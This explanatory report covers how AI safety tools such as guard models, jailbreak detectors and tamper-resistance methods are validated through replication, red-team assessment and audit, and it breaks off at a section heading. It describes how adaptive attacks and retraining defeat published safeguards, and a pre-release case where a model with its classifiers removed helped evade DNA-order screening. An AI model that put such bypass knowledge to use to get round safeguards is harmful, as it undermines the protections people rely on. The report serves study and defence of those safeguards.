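# Independent validation of AI safety tools: what academic replication, red-team certification and code audit each establish

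## The tools, their claims and the meaning of independent validation

An AI safety tool is software, or a trained model, meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour or misuse of an AI system. Companies that build products on large language models (programs trained on text that answer written requests, or prompts) place these tools around the model because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply with them. The makers publish figures for how well their tools work, and buyers, regulators and researchers have to decide how far to believe them. In independent validation, people whom the maker does not control check those claims.

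An input filter checks a prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Many filters are guard models, such as Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, which are trained to flag or block harmful inputs or outputs of another model. Jailbreak detectors look for prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, while prompt-injection detectors look for hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads. An agent sandbox restricts an AI system that acts on its own to certain files, commands and network connections, to limit the damage from an error or a hijacking. Tamper-resistance methods aim to make models that anyone can download hard to retrain for harmful use.

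Even tools of the same kind differ a good deal. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) put 33 supervision systems from 17 developers through the same tests and recorded how much harmful material each one caught, how often it flagged harmless material, how long it took and what it cost. On ordinary content moderation, the best specialised filters and the best general-purpose models both caught 93–96% of harmful items, but the filters typically ran about five times faster. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets. Waibl and colleagues ran the tests partly because of the state of existing comparisons, and they point to one index of 24 systems whose publisher sells guardrails and whose own products rank first in most categories.

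### One filter, three claims

A hypothetical company sells a prompt filter that it says blocks 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary prompts. The first figure implies an attack success rate of 1%, the share of attack attempts that get past a safeguard under stated conditions. The second is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a tool flags or blocks.

A customer who reads that sentence on a product page will probably take it to cover three claims.

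The performance claim is that the maker got the two numbers from a proper test, counted correctly, and would get similar numbers on prompts like those the customer receives. To check this, an outsider reruns the maker's test and then repeats the measurement on new prompts.

The resistance claim is that the filter withstands people trying to defeat it. A score on a fixed set of attacks does not establish this, because a real attacker who is blocked can change the wording and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because near-copies of a failed prompt tend to fail too, and an attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who tries at random. Testing the claim therefore requires people or programs acting as attackers,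 and a threat model that describes the attackers' knowledge, access and resources.

The third is the soundness claim, that the software has no exploitable flaws. The filter is a program as well as a classifier. It takes in text from strangers, may store that text in logs, and depends on other people's code. A bug in any of these parts might let an outsider read customers' prompts or switch the filter off, even if the classifier judges every prompt correctly. Checking for such bugs means reading the source code. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University's AI security incident response team said that vulnerabilities in AI systems can lie in the software around a model as well as in the model. She estimated that secure development practices would have removed about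 half of the vulnerabilities she had seen.

Evidence for one claim is weak support for the others. A filter's reported test scores can be accurate even if the first patient attacker gets past it, and flawless code can run a classifier that misses most attacks.

### What 99% and 1% mean in use

Even if both numbers are exactly right, their effect depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter checks 100,000 prompts.

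| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Ordinary prompts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All prompts | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 blocked prompts, 99 (about 9%) are attacks, and the rest come from people who did nothing wrong. If a share p of prompts are attacks, and the filter catches a share d of them and has a false positive rate f, then the share of blocked prompts that are attacks is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is small, this share depends mainly on f. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share from 9% to about 50%, while catching the one missed attack would barely change it. This is why *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection on changing traffic, measures detection at false positive rates as low as 0.1%.

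The filter is still useful if a block only triggers a closer look, because a blocked prompt is about 90 times more likely to be an attack than one picked at random. It is much less attractive if a block closes the user's account.

Test collections often hide the problem because they contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, used a mixture in which 88.2% of prompts were attacks, and describes it as deliberately constructed and unlike natural use. On that mixture, about 99.9% of the same hypothetical filter's blocks would be correct.

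The 1% false positive rate may also not hold on other prompts. Most detectors give each prompt a score, and the developer picks a threshold that only a chosen share of harmless prompts will exceed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. For MTK, a detector that looks at a language model's internal signals as it processes a prompt, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. At 27.2%, the 100,000 prompts in the example would produce about 27,000 wrongful blocks. The headline detection rate can also mislead, because it averages over kinds of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors that separated attacks from harmless prompts well overall but missed most prompts from a particular family of attacks at a strict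 threshold.

### Who checks, and what the checks are called

The terms for who does a check come from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being tested. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the product. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, a consumer group or, in some cases, a regulator. A third-party check is done by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

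A test by the filter's maker is a first-party check, a test by a bank before buying it is a second-party check, and a test by a university group with no stake in the maker or the bank would be a third-party check. An outside firm is not automatically a third party, because under the ISO/IEC definitions a consultant who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

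The names of the checks are less settled. Reproduction means rerunning the original authors' code and data to see whether they give the reported result. Replication means testing the claim again with new data, new code or another system. ACM, the computing society, defines replication more strictly, requiring the second team to build its materials entirely on its own. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the society used the two words the other way round until that year, when it swapped them to match other sciences. A badge on an older computing paper may therefore mean the opposite of what a reader expects.

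The work on MTK contains both. Tehabsim and colleagues first ran the released code at its original settings and got the same score for each prompt, a successful reproduction. The high false positive rates appeared when they switched to new calibration data. The two findings are compatible, but the reproduction alone would not have shown how the threshold behaves on real traffic.

"Academic replication" commonly covers both activities, as well as adaptive re-evaluation, in which researchers test a published defence against attackers who know its design and adapt to it. In a red-team assessment, people or programs act as attackers and search for failures within a limited time and scope. This resembles adaptive re-evaluation, but it usually tests a product or a system about to be released, and the result may be a private report.

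Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a named product or organisation meets written criteria. Tests may inform it, but a red team can report many failures without certifying anything, and a certifier can issue a certificate based on documents. When the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration, and the standard notes that no such statement is by itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation is recognition by a higher body that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial, so an accredited laboratory's name on a report does not show that the filter works. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, the organisation leaves certification to external bodies, so it does not stand behind certificates that cite its standards in the way buyers sometimes suppose.

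A code audit is an outside review of a stated version of source code for security flaws, but the word "audit" is also used more broadly. The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses it for any objective evaluation against requirements fixed beforehand, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for examining a whole AI company, including its governance and computer security. When a maker advertises that its filter has "passed an audit", it could mean any of these.

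The scope of each check is the versions, components, threats and period it covers. An audit of version 2.1 of the filter's code is not evidence about version 2.2 unless somebody has looked at what changed.

### Confirming the maker's work or testing it afresh

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) draws another useful distinction. The Forum is an industry body. According to its *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees and their representatives make up its operating board. The report covers the most advanced AI models, but the distinction applies easily to filters too.

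Confirmation examines how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or trace the reasoning from the results to the safety claim. Robustness assessment tests the same claims with different methods, chosen by the assessor, including deliberate attack. For the prompt filter, confirmation would involve recounting the blocks on the maker's own test prompts and asking whether the sample was large and varied enough to support a figure of 99%. A robustness assessment would involve gathering new prompts and writing new attacks.

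Confirmation catches mistakes well, but the assessor measures only what the maker chose to measure. If the maker's test set holds only English prompts, even a perfect confirmation leaves every other language untested. Fresh methods avoid this problem, but their results are harder to compare with the original. When the numbers differ, the cause may be the filter, the prompts or the scoring.

The Frontier Model Forum is less strict than the ISO/IEC definitions about who may do this work. It also allows a developer's own staff to take part in open-ended assessments, provided they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, that is a first-party check. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit, on its own, too weak to give outsiders credible assurance.

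### The parts of independence

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. In practice, control has several parts, and a checker can be independent in some but not others.

Money is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. Brundage and colleagues hold that payment should never depend on results and that no audit firm should rely heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit for a single client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Even a flat fee leaves evaluators with a reason to please the developer if they want another contract, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on a developer for future work.

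Who chooses the assessor is a separate question from who pays. A maker could pay into a common fund while someone else assigned the assessor, or a charity could pay for an assessor the maker picked. In an auditee-pays model, the organisation being examined both chooses the assessor and pays. AI companies currently work in much the same way. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that outside evaluations typically happen when the leading companies opt in, or when they commission and pay for them.

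Whoever controls the scope of a check, including which version to test, which attacks count and how many days the work may take, can shape the outcome without altering any results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry when they find something, because a narrow scope can let a company keep a commitment in form only. Access to evidence also limits a checker, since someone who can only type prompts into the filter will learn less than someone with the source code, the test data and the record of past failures.

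The last part is freedom to publish, which determines whether others learn of a bad result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds the freedom to repeat and continue the work. It examines a joint test of AI agents in which Kenya's participants were credited as co-authors, but the public record showed no right to rerun the evaluation or reuse its materials.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an arrangement that has some of these parts of independence but not others. The company offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment contingent on results, and lets them decline the money. It has given some of them early versions of models, models with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning. But assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published require its written approval before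 assessors publish findings about unreleased models. The company describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after going through it, but OpenAI still decides whether to give approval.

An outside research group often has the reverse problem. Tehabsim and colleagues worked from MTK's public release and put their own code and evaluation materials online. But the release omitted the procedure for setting the detector's threshold, so they had to approximate the makers' original test as closely as they could.

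## Academic replication: rerunning, retesting and attacking published results

Researchers can check a published result about a safety tool by rerunning the original code, measuring the tool on new data, or attacking it with full knowledge of its design. Each check is harder than the one before it and tests a stronger claim.

### Rerunning the original code

Rerunning a published experiment requires the paper's artifact, meaning its code, data and instructions. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for the artifacts of 744 papers that used machine learning and were published at the four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. The papers cover malware detectors and attacks on AI models as well as defences, so the results apply to AI safety tools only by analogy. The team allowed an hour to get each artifact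 working and up to ten hours to train a model. They counted a result as reproduced if the new figure was within 5% of the published one, and when attempts differed, they kept the more favourable result.

| | Papers | Share of all papers | Share of papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 744 | 100% | |
| Code available | 298 | 40% | 100% |
| Code ran | about 132 | 18% | 44% |
| Code gave the published result | 59 | 8% | 20% |

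The last row contains two reproduction rates, 20% of the papers with code and 8% of all the papers. The number of artifacts that ran is slightly uncertain. The counts for the four conferences include 166 artifacts that did not run, which leaves 132, or 44%, but the paper gives 42% elsewhere. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, reports 46%.

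None of these figures measures how often published results are false. Olszewski and colleagues had nothing to run for about 60% of the papers, and they gave some models that needed months of training only ten hours. Most of the failures they describe are mundane. The most common problem was that the authors had not recorded the versions of software packages that had since changed. Other artifacts lacked files or instructions, and one program finished without producing any figures to compare.

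The project took more than eight person-years, so few teams could repeat it. Heye and colleagues have tried to automate part of the work with a language model that reads an artifact's instructions, runs commands and responds to the errors. It prepared a working setup for 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run.

A successful rerun shows that the published number came from the published code, but not that the code measures the right thing, because a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong number again. Suppose the maker of a prompt filter reports that it blocks 99% of prompts, based on a test script that counts a prompt as blocked whenever the filter crashes. Anyone who reruns the script will also count the crashes as blocks and get 99%.

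*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) found errors of this kind in research on AI systems that reproduce known security flaws in software. Of 18 artifacts, ten ran as supplied and one more ran after small repairs. The paper also examined a benchmark of 102 cases, each with a script that tries to trigger a particular flaw and reports whether it succeeded. In 58 cases, the flaw named in the script differed from the one on the case's label.

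A script that triggers a flaw should stop working once developers fix the flaw, so Chen also ran the scripts on the fixed versions of the software. Of the 30 cases that gave a verdict, 20 still showed the sign of success. One script crashed the program for a reason unrelated to the flaw and would crash any version. Chen also gave 19 scripts harmless input, and seven still reported success. Only two cases passed every check, though Chen did not complete every check on every case. The evidence comes from a single benchmark, and Chen calls the results exploratory.

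Researchers could apply a similar control to a safety filter by rerunning the test with the filter switched off. If the share of attacks that fail barely changes, the model behind the filter was refusing them anyway, and the filter contributed little.

### When the model has changed or gone

A commercial model runs on its provider's computers, so researchers can send it prompts but cannot keep a copy. If the provider retires the model, nobody outside the company can rerun experiments that used it. If the provider gives the model's name to an updated version, a rerun uses a different model, possibly without the researcher noticing.

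Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to reproduce published results that relied on commercial language models. They started with 85 papers on language models from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team got only five of the 18 working. It repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range of the new ones. Two of the five studies reproduced only in part, and the other three did not reproduce at all.

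The widest gap was in a study of translating code between programming languages. The original paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, compared with about 46% to 55% in the reruns. The paper called its model only "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a dated version, and a wrong choice is one possible reason for the gap. At least four of the 18 studies relied on models that OpenAI had already withdrawn, which repairs could not fix.

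Results also vary by chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In one of the five studies, the same measure under the same settings ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs. A paper based on a single run could have reported any figure in that range.

Naming a dated version of a model helps replication, but only until the provider retires that version. OpenAI says it makes no changes to dated versions that would affect their output, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well that promise holds in practice.

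Experiments on AI safety tools face the same problem whenever they use a commercial model. The model may be the one the filter protects, in which case the attack success rate depends on both the model and the filter. It may also be the filter itself, as with some of the general-purpose models that Waibl and colleagues compared, or the grader that decides whether an answer was harmful. Researchers can avoid the problem by using models they can download and store.

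Some conferences test artifacts and award badges to those that pass. A badge is evidence that the code worked for somebody at the time, but it can go out of date. At USENIX Security 2022, 114 papers applied and 65 received the badge for reproduced results. Olszewski and colleagues later followed the instructions for 19 of the papers that had applied and agreed with the badges for 15. Changed software packages and missing access permissions explained most of the disagreements. Angermeir and colleagues looked at 16 papers whose artifacts carried a "reusable" badge and found that half no longer met the requirements a year later.

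A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that a tool does not work, but it leaves the published figure supported only by the authors' own report.

### Testing on new data

Developers train guard models on large collections of harmful prompts, which may include prompts from public benchmarks. Because of this overlap, which researchers call contamination, a high benchmark score may partly reflect memorization.

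*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The models included products from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI. Each model received each prompt once, and a program sorted its reply into "block" or "allow". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, classifying 85.3% of all prompts correctly, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones.

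Those two figures are not directly comparable because the sets contained different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guard model that lets almost everything through will get those 500 right, so it will score much better on the public set even if it catches the same share of attacks in both.

Young's percentages are detailed enough to correct for this. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. At most ten of those 49 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29–36%. The same calculation for four other models gives the last two columns below.

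| Guard model | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

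The drop is real and large for the three highest-scoring models. But LlamaGuard-3-8B missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its apparent 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the different proportions of harmful and benign prompts in the two sets.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored almost as well on new prompts as on old ones, and Young suggests that it may therefore be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B for real use. It also caught more of the new attacks. But it did poorly on both sets of prompts, so the small gap is a weak reason to prefer it. It blocked 25.7% of the harmless prompts, and in 11.1% of cases it answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

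Young favours contamination as the explanation for the drop but accepts that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts also differed from the public ones in style. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while most of the new ones are less direct, so a guard model that had never seen either set might still do worse on the new one. Testing models on new prompts written in the old style would help to separate the two explanations, because a drop there would point to memorisation rather than difficulty with indirect requests. Either explanation gives a buyer reason to distrust the 91%.

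The study has other limits. It used only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points, though a 57-point drop is far larger than that. The new prompts came from the study itself, and Young notes that this may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed. All the prompts were single messages in English, so the results do not cover other languages or attacks that unfold over a conversation.

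A company can also get into legal trouble for advertising an accuracy figure that does not hold up on other material. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a deceptive-advertising case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and the tool's model had training suited only to academic writing. The settlement order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The maker of a safety filter could make the same mistake by testing on one kind of prompt and advertising the result for all prompts.

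If a tool scores as well on new data as it did in the published test, memorisation is unlikely to explain the original score, and the performance claim gains support, at least for similar material. If it scores lower, the published figure does not apply to the new data, though it may still be accurate for the old. Neither result shows how the tool performs against an attacker who adapts after being blocked.

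### Attacking a published defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

A successful attack on a defence is stronger evidence than a failed one. If the attackers stay within the defence's threat model and the testers score the results correctly, a 90% success rate refutes a claim that the rate is near zero. A failed attack shows only that those attackers, with that budget, did not find a way through. This is still some evidence for the defence, and it is stronger when the attackers were skilled, knew the design and had plenty of time.

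Much of the argument over any defence is about whether the new attackers stayed within its threat model, as in the dispute over tamper resistance.

### The dispute over tamper resistance

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. An attacker can therefore train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented a defence called TAR and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of such retraining, where earlier safeguards had given way after a handful. (In each step, the training program makes one small adjustment to the weights.)

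TAR works by rehearsing the attack. During training, it simulates tampering with the model, measures how unsafe the tampered version is, and adjusts the original so that the same tampering would do less damage. It also penalises changes that make the model less useful. In simplified form, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of U(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × C(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after simulated tampering, U measures how unsafe that version is, C measures how much ordinary ability the defended model has lost, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. The average is taken over the simulated attacks. The second term is necessary because a model with random weights would be very hard to misuse but also useless.

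Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attackers, many of them not used in its training. Their threat model covered attackers with full access to the weights but limited computing power (enough for 500 steps, for example) and excluded attackers who only write prompts. They included some of the 26 because those attackers had broken earlier versions of TAR. This is sensible engineering, but it means the developers had already adjusted the method to part of its own test.

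In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and one other safeguard of this type. They concluded that even testing such defences is extremely difficult and can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They did not dismiss the whole approach, which could still make attacks harder, but they advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models and to examine those rigorously. In the first version (2024), they also warned that flawed tests could mislead policymakers and developers deciding whether to deploy a model.

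Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then built *TamperBench*, a common test for tamper resistance. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one. They excluded settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth, because a less capable model is less useful to an attacker. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks.

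Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without added defence. The version with TAR did better by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that TAR preserved the model's ordinary abilities, but their experiments on refusals used a different test, which measured how well the model held a conversation.

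When a defence fails an outside test, its developers can object that the testers implemented it badly. Hossain and colleagues largely avoided this objection by using weights that the developers had released. In a further experiment, they trained seven defences themselves on three models, using the settings from the original papers. Most made little difference to harmfulness after an attack, and two badly damaged the Llama models' abilities. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

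The defences did better against weaker attackers. When the team sharply restricted one of the attacks and tuned the defences against it, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, though the gains on other models were smaller. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or more with every defence. Booster's developers could fairly claim that it works against a casual attacker, but not that it makes the model safe to release if determined attackers are the concern.

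These results do not overturn everything in the original TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to remove expert knowledge about dangerous subjects, but *TamperBench* tested only whether models refuse harmful requests. One of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* also falls outside the original threat model, which covers only retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that this threat model is too narrow, because people who run a model on their own machines have easier ways to interfere with it. A defence can work against the attacks in its threat model and still give little protection if attackers have an easier route.

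TAR's claim of hundreds of steps was also modest for the field. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other researchers who red-teamed the defences found that the best resist several hundred.

### Layered safeguards under two attacks

Because single safeguards fail, developers often use several at once and hope that each will catch what the others miss. The gain depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. If one safeguard lets through a share p₁ of attacks and another lets through p₂, the share that gets past both is

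p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, they will miss 5.5%.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, including a guard model, on 100 harmful requests. Some requests are easier to get past any safeguard than others, so they first set a baseline by running the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards and comparing which requests succeeded. The correlation between the two runs was 0.62. The attacker may have written different prompts for the same request in each run, so this figure cannot be used directly in the formula, which assumes that both safeguards see the same prompt.

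The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but the difficulty of the requests explained much of the overlap. No pair of safeguards overlapped more than the two baseline runs by an amount the study could reliably detect. The experiment therefore gave no clear sign that any two safeguards shared a weakness particular to them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the measurement with a second type of attack, using one-thirtieth of the search budget. The finding about overlap held, but a second finding, about the guard model, did not. Under the first attack, the guard model was the only safeguard that blocked most attempts, and it cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. The second attack got past it 19% of the time, about six times as often, despite the much smaller budget. Someone who had seen only the first experiment might have concluded that the guard model was nearly enough by itself.

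The 3% was a correct measurement of one attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the attacker, the model it protects and the other safeguards around it. They do not present their results as a correction of the earlier papers, because their attacks were harder than the ones the safeguards' developers had originally faced. This point also applies to many other adaptive retests.

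The whole stack's behaviour was also hard to predict from its parts. Combining the separate results for each safeguard gave an expected false refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts. A company that buys several independently tested filters still has to test them together.

### Why a retest can mislead

Small changes to the setup of a retest can change its result. Young ran five of the guard models with seven different templates for the instructions that accompany each prompt. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but that of ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard model from Google, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Two teams using different templates could therefore disagree by 20 points about ShieldGemma-2B without either having made a mistake.

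Grading causes similar trouble. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven downloadable models and at first found that attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against Meta's Llama-3-8B and 40.8% of the time against its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. The program that graded the answers looked for a fixed list of refusal phrases, all typed with straight apostrophes. Llama-3.1-8B often used curly ones, so the program counted at least 49 of its refusals as successful attacks. With 250 prompts per model, that error accounts for nearly 20 points of the 24-point gap. When a language model graded the same answers by their content, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. Niloy and Rahaman have yet to check this second grader against human judgement, so the new figures are provisional.

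Before counting a failed replication against a tool, testers need to rule out differences in version, settings and grading. The simplest way is to reproduce the original result first and then change one thing at a time, as Tehabsim and colleagues did with the detector MTK. If testers reproduce the original figure and it then falls when only the prompts change, the prompts are the likely cause. Testers who cannot reproduce the original figure have a much weaker case against the tool.

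A successful replication also has a narrow scope. When the maker retrains a filter or changes its blocking threshold, or the customer uses it with a different model, the old result becomes indirect evidence. For this reason, Olszewski and colleagues treat replication as something that builds up over many attempts, and they caution that no single attempt proves a result true or false.

Outsiders cannot even begin to test many commercial products. Young left out commercial services, including OpenAI's moderation tool and Anthropic's classifiers, because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Those terms are unlikely to deter attackers. The restriction also skews the published record, because open tools accumulate known failures while closed ones may have none simply because no independent researcher has tested them. Outsiders usually need the maker's permission to test a closed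 product thoroughly, often as part of a red-team assessment that the maker has commissioned.

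## Red-team assessment: what a search for failures measures

In a red-team assessment, a tool's maker and the testers usually begin by agreeing on which attackers to imitate. For the hypothetical prompt filter, the threat model might describe a stranger with an ordinary account, a few hundred dollars and a week to spare. Testers who imitate that stranger will learn nothing about what an employee who can change the filter's settings could do, so the choice of attacker limits what the result can show.

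### From threat model to retest

Testers who can only send prompts see what an outside attacker would see, but when a request fails, they often cannot tell which safeguard stopped it. Makers can help by giving them versions with some safeguards switched off.

SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, worked this way before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help users evade the safety screening of DNA orders. In the versions with full safeguards, separate classifiers blocked every request. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Testers who saw only the complete product would have missed this weakness, which matters because attackers may get past the classifiers and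 some trusted customers may use the model without them.

Testers also differ in skill. OpenAI separates red teaming, which stress-tests safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists judge how much a model's answers would help a novice. A virologist can tell a dangerous answer from a plausible but useless one, but may be bad at getting past a filter. Commercial assessors sell a mix of skills. For example, Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers an automated attacker, a crowd of more than 15,000 people and a hand-picked group of experts. Testers' budgets may be set in hours, dollars or attempts, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

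Before the attacks start, the two sides need a rule for counting a success. The rule might require one harmful answer or answers to a list of questions. Borderline cases are common. In SecureBio's test, the model sometimes swapped the dangerous material for something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this lowers the direct risk but noted that the same help could still apply to harmful material. A tester who counted the swap as a safe response would have reported a better score for the same behaviour.

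A person or a program then grades each attempt against the rule, and the testers write their report. A customer can use the report only if it gives the version tested, the threat model, the effort spent and the seriousness of each failure. Assessors have no common scale for seriousness, but *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026. The proposed scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how broad its scope is and how easily people can deploy it. It is modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

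Finally, the developer fixes what it can and the testers try again. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and with the classifiers off, the new version refused every request in the same test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The retest is good evidence that OpenAI corrected the behaviour SecureBio had reported. It is weaker evidence that the new version refuses similar requests outside the test, because a developer can fix only the known cases. Testers can check for this by adding new attacks to the retest.

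### One failure and a run of clean trials

A single confirmed failure refutes a claim that no failure exists, without any need for statistics. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, put its design through a security review and did not deliberately plant a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute wanted to see whether AI models could find a route by themselves, and that both Astra models did. The institute had disabled the models' own cyber safeguards, so the result concerns the network's defences and the models' skill.

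A clean result is much weaker evidence, as is a failed attack on a published defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

How much weaker depends partly on the number of trials. Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

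(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true success rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20. The table applies the formula to several run lengths and shows what would happen if the true rate were exactly at the bound and an attacker made 1,000 independent attempts.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
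|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 900 | 0.33% | 96% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

The true rate may be lower than the bound, or even zero. But 900 clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate high enough that a persistent attacker would almost certainly get through. Testers would need about 58,000 clean trials to reduce the figure in the last column to 5%.

### When attackers choose their attempts

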